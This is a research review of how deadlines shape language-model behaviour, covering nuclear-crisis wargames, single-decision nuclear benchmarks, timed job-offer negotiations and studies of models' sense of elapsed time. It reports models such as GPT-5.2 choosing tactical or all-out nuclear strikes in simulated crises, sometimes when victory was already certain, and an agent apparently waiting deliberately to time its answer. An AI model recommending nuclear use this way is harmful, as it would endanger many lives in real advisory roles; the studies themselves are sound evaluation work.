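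The newest related test, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 3, 2026), examines how current models answer questions about nuclear policy. Scale AI developed it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The answers could show whether a model favours escalation in general, but testing the deadline effect requires an opponent and a limited number of turns.

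## Whether the deadline itself causes the escalation

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* presents "the deadline effect" as one of the most policy-relevant findings of Payne's tournament. In its account, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained until "explicit deadlines were introduced", and then escalated sharply. The deadline games also used different scenarios, though this account could suggest that Payne reran the same crises with a time limit. The time limit, the scenario or both could therefore have caused the escalation.

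### Different scenarios as well as different time limits

In the open-ended scenarios, the leaders read that backing down would look weak, but they read nothing about nuclear weapons. Three of the four deadline scenarios bring up nuclear weapons. In the standoff scenario, the leaders read that it is "difficult to achieve decisive results through conventional means alone". In the first-strike scenario, they read that success requires "decisive nuclear action". In the regime survival scenario, they read about the nuclear taboo, but also that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation.

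The table lists this wording next to GPT-5.2's peaks. In two games an accident raised GPT-5.2's action to all-out war, and for these the table lists the level the model chose.

| Scenario | Turn limit in the story | Nuclear weapons in the scenario text | National survival at stake | GPT-5.2's peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | No | No | 125 to 250 |
| Power transition | None | No | No | 175 to 450 |
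| Resources | 15 | No | No | 450 and 725 |
| Standoff | 12 | Yes | No | 850 and 950 |
| First strike | 15 | Yes | Yes | 950 and 950 |
| Regime survival | 20 | Yes | Yes | 725 and 725 |

The resource scenario is the only one with a deadline and no nuclear wording. GPT-5.2 escalated further there than in most open-ended games, but not as far as in the standoff or first-strike games. So only two games provide evidence for a deadline effect that nuclear wording can't explain. GPT-5.2 won one of them with a nuclear strike on the last turn, which is the best single piece of evidence that the deadline mattered.

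Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the study can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story, because the deadlines are part of the scenarios. Payne argues, however, that each model behaved in a characteristic way across scenarios, which suggests that the big shifts were responses to time and not to the details of any one scenario.

This reply is only partly convincing. Claude's and Gemini's average actions hardly changed between the two groups of games, so the alarming scenarios clearly don't make every model more aggressive. But by the same evidence, deadlines don't either. GPT-5.2 reacted to something that had little effect on the other two models, and their results don't show what it was.

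A better argument for Payne's view is that GPT-5.2 escalated in all four deadline scenarios, although they describe quite different crises. The most obvious thing they have in common is a time limit. But defeat would also be more final in these scenarios than in the open-ended ones. A leader can recover from looking weak to allies, but not from losing the last mineral deposits or the government. The size of the loss can matter far more than the deadline when a leader calculates what a last escalation has to achieve.

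### Scenarios without an enforced deadline

Payne also mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 faced the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. It tended to de-escalate, even though the scenario described striking first as necessary for survival. This is evidence that frightening wording alone wasn't enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate.

Payne doesn't report how many such games there were or how far GPT-5.2 went in them, which makes the comparison much less useful. The opponent may also have been different. One footnote cites a first-strike game between GPT-5.2 and Claude, but in the final tournament GPT-5.2 played both of its first-strike games against Gemini, which chose all-out war on turn 4 of one of them.

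The timing is also odd, because in the final tournament GPT-5.2 had already chosen 950 by turn 5 of a first-strike game, ten turns before the limit. Enforcement doesn't change how the program runs the game until turn 15, so it could have affected GPT-5.2 by turn 5 only through what the model read about the deadline. The exact wording of the two prompts therefore matters a great deal.

There may have been another difference in the prompts. A complaint on the project's public code page quotes a note from the program for the deadline games. In the note, Payne tells the models that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake" and asks for careful consideration. If the program for the open-ended games lacks this note, the models in the deadline games had an extra reason to consider nuclear weapons.

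Two footnotes about turn 40 complicate the question further. The open-ended games stopped at turn 40 and the models knew it, so turn 40 was effectively a deadline. In a resource game that reached turn 40, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that it wanted to recover territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". In the 15-turn version, it used a nuclear weapon on the last turn. If the footnotes are accurate, running out of turns wasn't enough to make GPT-5.2 use nuclear weapons, and the explicit winner-takes-all deadline may have made the difference. Several of the paper's footnotes contain errors, so this is little more than a reason to check the records.

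Claude was losing an open-ended game against GPT-5.2 at turn 40. It called its position "catastrophic", announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175), then threatened GPT-5.2's cities instead (850) and won. This closely resembles what GPT-5.2 did in the deadline games. Most of Claude's open-ended games ended long before turn 40, so its steady averages may understate how sensitive it is to running out of time.

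### What nuclear use costs in the score

Under the published rules, nuclear use carries no score penalty. Territory moves toward the side that chooses the higher action, and a nuclear attack on an opponent fighting with conventional weapons brings an additional territorial advantage. A side can attack the enemy's capital and still win, as GPT-5.2 did in the regime survival game.

Nuclear use wears down both sides' forces, by as much as 70% of their conventional strength in a turn of all-out war. But losses on the last turn can't affect later play, and an accident on that turn can only gain more territory. In a simple example, one side is slightly behind on the last turn, and each side chooses between conventional fighting and a limited nuclear strike.

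| | Leading side fights conventionally | Leading side uses a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Trailing side fights conventionally** | Leading side wins | Leading side wins |
| **Trailing side uses a nuclear weapon** | Trailing side wins | Leading side wins |

If the players care only about winning, the trailing side has nothing to lose from a nuclear strike on the last turn, and the strike may turn a loss into a win. The leading side also has nothing to lose from a strike, which protects its lead. The last turn therefore isn't a game of chicken, because neither player has a reason to swerve.

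The top rung is a partial exception, because both sides are destroyed if both launch all-out attacks. But a leading side that fears this can stop one rung lower, at 950, and concede a gap of only 50 points. The rules don't give a score for mutual destruction, so we can't calculate how hard a player should try to avoid it.

GPT-5.2's stated concern about retaliation on the last turn suggests that a model may still have treated the situation as chicken. Payne notes that the code doesn't specify a state's ultimate goal. But in another game GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric", so it had identified what decided the outcome. Its choice could reflect a willingness to risk nuclear war or an accurate reading of the rules. These explanations have very different implications for a real crisis, which continues after the deadline.

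The scoring can't explain the whole difference between the two groups of games, because GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games under the same territorial rules. If the deadline did have such a large effect, the scoring could explain why, because the rules gave GPT-5.2 no lasting reason to hold back once a deadline gave it a reason to act immediately.

### Accidents, leaders and luck

Accidents in Payne's simulation can only escalate an action. Real orders also go wrong in the other direction, for example when a message doesn't arrive or an officer refuses to fire. Of the 46 accidents in the 21 games, 34 happened to the state that Payne had designated as the aggressor.

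A single accident can change how a game is counted. If a model threatens the enemy's forces with nuclear weapons (350), any accident turns the threat into at least a tactical nuclear strike (450). A nuclear test (250) can also become a strike if the accident raises it by two rungs or more. Removing the accidents from the records wouldn't remove all their effects, because the opponent may have escalated in response.

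However, accidents don't explain GPT-5.2's change. If its two accidental all-out wars are counted at the levels it chose, its median peak in deadline games falls from 900 to about 788, still far above the 175 in open-ended games. Open-ended games also left more time for accidents, since they lasted about 22 turns on average, compared with 11 for deadline games.

The descriptions of the two leaders also influenced play. Payne describes State Beta's leader as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Playing this leader, Gemini wrote of its own "intuitive with bravado" style and called its unpredictability a tool. Payne takes such remarks as evidence that Gemini resembles a "madman", but Claude also wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" in the same role. So some of what looks like a model's personality is repeated from its instructions. The role doesn't determine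 everything, though, since GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy.

The difference between the leaders could explain GPT-5.2's change only if the model played the more aggressive leader more often under a deadline, and Payne doesn't report how often it played that leader.

The number of games is small, as Payne acknowledges. Excluding the game it played against itself, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of four open-ended games and in all eight deadline games. If those nine games had been spread at random over the twelve, the chance that only one would be open-ended is about 2%, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference. That figure is uncertain, however, because games that share scenarios and opponents aren't fully independent.

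Running a thousand more games of the same kind would show very precisely how GPT-5.2 behaves in these two sets of scenarios, but it wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the stories differ along with the deadlines.

### Training texts and what a wargame measures

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer texts explain how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to live with a defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data.

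Nobody outside the AI companies can easily test this explanation, and Panda and Reddie present it as plausible rather than proven. It explains the generally high level of escalation better than it explains a difference between two groups of games, since GPT-5.2 had the same training in both. But their point about defeat may apply specifically to deadlines. A model that is certain to lose on the next turn would have been trained on many examples of leaders who fight on in that position, and few of leaders who accept the loss.

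Panda and Reddie credit Payne with the hypothesis that training with human feedback makes models escalate. Payne suggests nearly the opposite, that this training restrained GPT-5.2 until the deadline overcame the restraint. The two explanations are compatible. A model could learn about coercion from books, learn caution from human raters, and use what it learned about coercion when caution means certain defeat.

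League and Dawson doubt that training texts are the main cause, because if those texts alone made models escalate, the players in their wargame should have escalated before one side received an explicit goal. But they accept that they ran too few games to settle the question.

Panda and Reddie also object to treating games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment, in which professionals draw on their experience and unspoken beliefs and discuss their reasoning afterwards. A game played only by models provides data about models. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that abstract scenarios in which models use nuclear weapons against each other offer limited insight into real escalation.

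This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what human leaders would do near a deadline. It is less of an objection here, because this report is about how language model agents behave. The artificial scenarios are still a problem, because a model might behave differently when advising a real government than when playing a fictional one.

### One decision in a final round

Single-decision tests give researchers much more control because every run starts from the same position. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) sets its decision in the final round, just before a summit that will permanently freeze the situation. The model advises a country called Alpha, whose leadership expects it to "WIN". A nuclear launch eliminates Alpha's opponent, Beta, which can't retaliate, and immediately wins the game.

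The experiment varies how much of the disputed resource each country holds. Each cell in the table gives the share of 30 runs in which the model launched, with the English-prompt result listed before the Japanese-prompt result.

| Model | Far behind (10% to 55%) | Level (30% each) | Far ahead (55% to 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
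| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |

In the English runs, Claude Opus came closest to what game theory predicts for a last escalation. It usually launched when it was about to lose and never when it was level or ahead. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs in every condition, including French and Portuguese.

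A launch gained GPT-5.2 nothing when it was far ahead. A country gains ground only by applying more pressure than its opponent, and Beta can't go above level 8 on the 10-level scale. Alpha could therefore have guaranteed that it kept its lead and won by choosing level 8. Yet GPT-5.2 justified one launch by citing the "residual uncertainty" of any other move. It may have launched because it misunderstood the rules, or because the game doesn't penalize launches.

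GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons here when victory was certain, which weakens the idea that it uses them only when a deadline makes defeat certain. But without runs from an earlier round, we don't know what effect the deadline itself had. The game also isn't chicken, because Beta has no way to punish a launch.

When Claude Sonnet was far ahead, adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%, although the rest of the prompt was still in English. In Japanese, Sonnet often wrote about moral costs and civilian lives, which the prompt never mentions. If one sentence about the language of analysis can have so large an effect, a sentence about nuclear weapons as strategic tools could plausibly affect Payne's deadline games too.

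### Nuclear choices without a final round

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Scale AI's NDM Bench, also tests single decisions, but without an instruction to win or a rule that rewards a launch. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses among three options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

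The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in one of the two single-decision studies, and launched nearly every time in the other. The studies differ in many ways, but the rules are an obvious possible cause. In the final-round game, a launch wins immediately and nobody can strike back. We therefore can't say how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons without describing the game.

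Jensen and colleagues also tested wording like that in Payne's deadline scenarios. They added a sentence about a threat to the state's survival, followed by one that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The pair raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly. Jensen and colleagues always added the sentences in pairs, so the results don't show whether the threat to the state's survival or the suggestion of a nuclear strike caused the increases.

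An increase of 4.2 points can add up over the many decisions in a game. If each turn of an 11-turn game carried an extra 4% chance of a nuclear choice, independently of the other turns, the chance of at least one such choice would rise by up to 36 points. In Payne's tournament, the share of GPT-5.2's games with tactical nuclear use rose by 83 points, from one in six to all of them. On this rough estimate, the wording could account for part of the change but not most of it. The true contribution could be larger, though, because Payne's wording is stronger and one nuclear choice tends to lead to others.

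The choice of country made more difference than the added sentences. The models' average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies, but a test of deadlines still has to keep the model's role the same.

A single answer establishes little, because all five runs of a prompt agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 21% of the prompts. Payne had GPT-5.2 play each deadline scenario only twice, which is too few games to compare the scenarios.

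### An experiment that varies only the time left

Isolating the effect of a deadline requires holding the scenario, stakes, scoring, roles and opponent fixed and changing only how much time remains. Neither Payne's tournament nor the two single-decision studies do this. Chupilkin came close by comparing otherwise identical games in which the number of periods was either announced or hidden, but those games had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma rather than Chicken.

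The simplest method would be to save a crisis partway through and continue it several times, changing only the stated number of turns left. For example, one side might be slightly behind after ten turns, and the model would be told that it had one, five or twenty turns left. Because the history, including the opponent's behaviour, would be identical each time, any consistent difference in the model's next move would come from what it was told about time. The final-round study could be adapted similarly, by moving the summit from one round away to five.

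GPT-5.2 would be a poor choice for that test. It already launches in almost every run, so a closer deadline could hardly raise the rate. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 when it is far behind would be more informative, because its 90% launch rate in the final round could fall if it had more time. A current model would be better still, as long as it sometimes chooses not to launch.

Three further changes would show why a deadline matters, if it does:

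- **Position:** The model should be behind in some runs, and level or ahead in others. If it escalates because it is running out of chances to recover, the deadline should matter mainly when it is behind. If it also escalates when it is ahead, it may be responding to urgent language or trying to protect its lead.
- **Stakes:** Half of the runs should describe a limited loss and half a threat to national survival. This would separate the effect of Payne's wording from the effect of time, and show whether the two reinforce each other as game theory predicts.
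- **Scoring:** In half of the runs, nuclear war should leave both sides worse off than yielding, and the model should know this. The last turn would then really be a game of chicken. If the deadline effect disappeared, Payne's result would probably owe a lot to the lack of a penalty.

The experiment should record what the model chose before any accident, or leave accidents out. It should let the opponent accept a compromise. The condition without a deadline needs an ending the model can't predict.

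Running this experiment with single decisions would be affordable. It would take about 80 runs per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20% to 40%. Three amounts of time, three positions, two descriptions of the stakes and two scoring rules make 36 conditions, or 2,880 decisions, compared with 3,240 in the final-round study's main experiment. Full games would cost more, but researchers could limit them to the conditions in which time made a difference.

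League and Dawson have proposed a similar experiment that uses one fixed version of a model and one scenario. They would vary whether the model receives a goal and whether it chooses its moves from a list or describes its own. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. Their plan doesn't vary the time left, but doing so would only require changing one number in the prompt.

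## Negotiating against a clock

Sehgal and colleagues ran negotiations in which they varied only what the agents knew about the time left. The agents bargained over a job offer, not territory, and the deadline was measured in seconds. Most pairs failed to reach a deal in time, but refusal to give way was not the main reason.

### A job offer with a time limit

Two copies of the same model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. They have to agree on salary, start date, location, vacation, a training budget, the first salary review and the start of insurance. Each has a private table that assigns points to every option.

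On salary, one side's gain is the other's loss, but both sides want the largest training budget. Other issues allow a trade. If the candidate gets ten days of vacation instead of none, the candidate gains 4,000 points and the manager loses 1,200. With the earliest start date, the manager gains 4,000 and the candidate loses 1,200. Both gain overall if each gets their way on the issue they care about more.

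On each turn, an agent writes a message and can propose a package, accept the other side's latest proposal or walk away. Walking away is worth 4,500 points to either side. Even the agents' first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, so both would have done much better under many possible deals than by walking away. But each side wants the other to concede, which makes the talks a mild form of chicken.

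The two agents have 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Both know that speech uses up time at 150 words per minute. The clock also runs while the model generates its answer. The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT in November 2025. Its messages averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds of speech.

In one condition, the agents received the time limit only at the start. In the other, they also received the remaining time on each turn, such as "137 seconds left". Each percentage for a single time limit comes from 100 negotiations, and the last row combines all three limits.

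| Time limit | Deals when told the limit once | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations at every limit from five messages to nine. Only 5 of these 500 negotiations failed, each because an agent chose to walk away.

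### Failing to act is not the same as holding out

In the timed talks without a countdown, pairs exchanged an average of 6.7 messages. Under a turn limit, 99% of pairs reached a deal in five messages, so most pairs in the timed talks probably had enough turns to agree but didn't.

The 4% rate is poor evidence of resolve, because an agent determined to make the other side yield should have held out under a turn limit too. Sehgal and colleagues warn that time limits and turn limits aren't perfectly comparable, since an agent with a turn limit doesn't have to estimate the time or keep its messages short.

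The last offer in each negotiation was also worth about the same to the two sides combined, roughly 19,500 points, with and without a countdown. This doesn't rule out larger concessions with a countdown, because the total doesn't show how the points were divided. If the manager gives up 1,200 points of salary, the candidate gains 1,200 and the total stays the same.

Comparing individual offers gives better evidence. Among offers worth the same to the agent receiving them, and under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher when the agent could see a countdown than when it couldn't.

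The agents used the countdown to decide whether to accept an offer, but two-thirds of those negotiations still failed. One reason may be that the agents barely shortened their messages, which averaged 87 words with the countdown and 93 without it. Messages half as long would have given them nearly twice as many turns.

When Sehgal and colleagues stopped deducting time for speech, the countdown mattered most at intermediate time limits. With 15 seconds, hardly any pairs agreed, whether or not they saw the countdown. It raised the agreement rate from 1% to 84% with 30 seconds, and from 83% to 96% with 60 seconds. With two minutes or more, all or nearly all pairs agreed even without it.

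### Reminders, countdowns and mental arithmetic

A countdown shows an agent how much time is left, but it is also a repeated reminder of the deadline. To separate these effects, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the number with the words "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" on every turn. Agents reached more deals with this message than with the countdown, although the message didn't include the time remaining.

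The agents therefore mainly needed a push to act on the deadline, rather than more exact information. The reminder is also partly an instruction about how to act, whereas an agent given a countdown has to work that out itself. The reminder appeared from early in the talks, when the deadline wasn't yet close. An agent that responds to such wording might also hurry when an opponent falsely claims that time is short, though the experiment didn't test this.

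In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested three models with two more variations. In one, they repeated the total time limit on every turn but didn't give the time left. In the other, they told each agent to estimate the elapsed time before acting, by dividing the number of words so far by 2.5 words per second. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each variation had its own comparison groups, so the first and last columns contain two figures.

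| Model | Told the limit once | Limit repeated | Told to track time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40%, 43% | 47% | 56% | 68%, 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2%, 2% | 7% | 36% | 23%, 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19%, 16% | 16% | 14% | 28%, 35% |

Repeating the deadline helped two of the models a little and didn't help GPT-5-mini. If the agents had simply forgotten it, the reminder should have helped much more.

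GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when instructed to track time than when shown a countdown. Working out a rough estimate of the elapsed time apparently helped the model more than a prompt that gave the exact time remaining. The estimate was slightly too low because it left out the time the model spent generating its answers. The conversation already contained everything needed for the estimate, but the model didn't reliably make one without the instruction.

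GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it had to track time. The drop was much larger without the charge for speech. Under the three time limits, it then closed 95% to 98% of deals when told the limit once, but only 21%, 52% and 60% when told to track time. Sehgal and colleagues don't know why. Tracking time may itself have used up time, since this model already writes a lot of hidden reasoning before each message.

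### Models that used up their time

The original experiment included seven models, two of them with different reasoning settings. The percentages below are averages over the three time limits, and the last three columns describe the talks without a countdown. Tokens are the word fragments a model writes in.

| Model | Deals, told once | Deals, countdown | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message |
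|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 | 208 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 | 615 |
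| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 | 785 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 |

The six configurations that almost never reached a deal all averaged fewer than four messages per negotiation. Qwen3-8B with reasoning and GPT-5 used much of their time on hidden reasoning, so they had little time left to bargain. Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached a deal in almost a third of its negotiations, which suggests that more reasoning can make an agent worse at meeting a deadline.

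GPT-5.1 instead seems to have run out of time because its messages were too long. At 216 words, each took about 86 seconds to say, so even a six-minute limit allowed only four. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude failed because it was bad at this negotiation, but when it ran without reasoning, its messages were almost as long as GPT-5.1's. The published turn-limit test covers only GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so we can't tell whether Claude would have closed deals with more turns.

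Such low rates make the countdown's influence hard to measure because of floor effects. A model that almost never reaches a deal with a countdown can't do much worse without one. Only five of the ten comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit from the countdown, and two of those were rises from 0% to less than 4%. The same problem affects a second scenario, in which a start-up hires an animator. With six to eight minutes available, GPT-5.1-chat-latest never reached a deal without a countdown and reached one in 3% to 5% of cases with it.

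The models also changed during the research. GPT-5.1-chat-latest is a label that OpenAI can attach to a new version at any time, and its success rate with a countdown fell from 32% in the original experiment to about 23% in May. By then, Qwen3-8B's original hosting service had stopped offering it, and the earlier results didn't reproduce on another service. Sehgal and colleagues therefore compare the variations only with negotiations from the same period.

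The experiments had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would agree on seven issues in four minutes, particularly without a visible clock. Some of the failures may have happened because the task was too hard for the time allowed.

### Whether models know how much time has passed

Language models have some idea of how text relates to time. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair took longer to generate. They told the models that both answers were generated by the same model at a constant speed. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, and almost always when they also saw each answer's token count.

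Some models judge how long an answer took by its length, even when they are given timestamps. When Wang and colleagues provided token counts and timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time, the two smallest models were right only 13% to 16% of the time. The two reasoning models followed the timestamps and were right at least 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that models shortened their answers when a user was in a hurry, which fits the strong effect of the urgency reminder.

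Converting a token count into seconds is harder, because speed depends on the hardware. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) notes that 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on one system and 20 on another. Garikaparthi asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take. GPT-5's estimates were typically about six times too long, and GPT-4o's were nearly four times too long.

The models were also poor at estimating how long a task had taken after they finished it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. For longer tasks with several steps, it underestimated, reporting 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes. An agent that underestimates elapsed time this much could estimate that it had plenty of time left when the deadline had already passed.

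Newer models do better, mainly because they can look at a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (October 2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents ran in OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools and could check a clock at any point.

| Model | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times longer | Typical error in recalling elapsed time, without time cues |
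|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | about 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 5.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | about 2.6 times |

The last column comes from a separate test on 23 tasks, in which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long their finished work had taken. With timestamps visible, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4. Even recent models therefore seem to need such clues to estimate elapsed time well.

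An agent with a clock can still miss a deadline if it checks the clock too late. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds on a hard question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, noted that it wanted to keep to the requested time, and answered after 15 minutes. A four-minute negotiation would have ended before that first check.

Unlike in a negotiation, agents in these tasks were asked to work for a full period, and nothing happened if they ran over. Astra finished more than 5% late on about three-quarters of the shortest requests. The overrun was usually small enough that a user might not mind, but at a real deadline, being slightly late can be as bad as being very late.

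Astra's control over time could also make it a tougher negotiator. In 14 of the 158 runs the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then deliberately wait for the rest of the period. An agent that can do this could save its offer for the last second, as some people do to put pressure on the other side. The negotiation models from 2025 mostly seem to have run out of time by accident. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko didn't test bargaining, so it's unclear whether better timing would lead to more deals or more deliberate delay.

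The wording of a deadline also matters. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if there was still time to act. Some were always right when the question was conversational, but their accuracy fell by 25 to 62 percentage points when the same question was put in a different form. The models that failed always recommended acting, even when it was too late.

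### A counterpart with a built-in clock

When two language models fail to reach a deal, either one could be at fault. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by having each model bargain over a price against a program whose rules the researchers know. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the program has a secret price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive attitude. Another language model writes the program's messages but does not influence its decisions.

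The program never accepts an offer that is worse than its limit. For any other offer, its chance of accepting is:

σ(αΔ + βκ − γ(1 − √(k/K)) + h)

Here Δ is how far the offer is above the program's minimum, κ is the program's urgency, k is the current round and K is the last one. The term h depends on the model's recent concessions and the program's attitude. The constants α, β and γ weight each part, and σ converts the total into a probability.

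The square-root term is the deadline clock. It lowers the chance of acceptance early on and has no effect in the last round. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten rounds, γ is 2 and the other terms add up to 1.

| Round | √(k/K) | Chance of accepting the same offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 69% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 73% |

The square root rises fastest at the beginning, so more than half of the increase comes by round 5, although Zhang and colleagues write that it spreads the pressure over the later part of the talks. The program also doesn't make larger concessions in its own offers as the last round approaches. It therefore behaves quite differently from people, who often hold out and then settle at the end.

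From halfway through the negotiation, the program may also walk away if an offer is worse than its limit. If the offer falls short by a tenth of the whole price range, the chance that the program walks away rises from about 18% in round 5 to 43% by round 9. A model can bargain hard within the acceptable range without facing this risk, which grows only if it keeps making demands beyond the program's limit.

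Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models and three simple programs, each in 1,800 negotiations. Two-thirds of these allowed a deal acceptable to both sides. The table gives results from those negotiations for some of the models and programs. The available gain is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

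| Negotiator | Reached a deal | Share of the available gain | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 69% | Opens high and holds firm |
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 69% | Opens high and holds firm |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 61% | In between |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 53% | Tends to accept |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 100% | 52% | Opens high, then concedes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 19% | Tends to refuse |
| Simple program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 100% | 39% | Fixed |

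Nearly all the models easily reached a deal before the last round. Zhang and colleagues report how the talks ended for ten of them, and those talks almost never ran out of rounds. This finding agrees with GPT-5.1-chat-latest's near-perfect results under a turn limit and covers many more models.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, instead failed by walking away, which it did in almost half of the negotiations where a deal was possible. It never ran out of rounds, and the program it negotiated with never walked out. Crisis talks can therefore break down well before the deadline because an agent gives up on a settlement.

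The models' styles stayed much the same against different versions of the program. This suggests that each has a habitual way of conceding and doesn't adapt much to the opponent. Their estimates of the program's limit, urgency and attitude also didn't improve over the rounds. All 13 models gained less when the program's messages reliably reflected its attitude than when the messages were uninformative. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

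The experiments also varied whether the model or the program it negotiated with was under more time pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 74% of what was available when the program was under more pressure and 69% when Claude was. Grok 4.20's share fell from 61% to 60%, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 19%. Agreement rates hardly changed. Time pressure may have made Claude concede a little more, but a program under less pressure is also a tougher opponent, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

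### Too early, too late or not at all

Before language models, programmers usually wrote a negotiator's concessions as an explicit schedule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces this to formulas that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published in 1998, which calculate the next offer from the deadline and the opponent's behaviour. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a simulated haulage company called the "Deadline Exploiter" concedes in proportion to the fifth power of the time used. It has made 3% of its total concession after five of ten rounds, 17% after seven and 59% after nine.

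Another hand-written negotiator, *ChargingBoul* (2025), changes its behaviour only at the very end. Against a stubborn opponent, it lowers the minimum value it will accept from 0.5 to 0.3, and it does this later the more stubborn the opponent seems. In the example its designers give, the change happens in the last 3% of the negotiation. Such a program always takes the deadline into account because its rule for conceding uses the time as an input.

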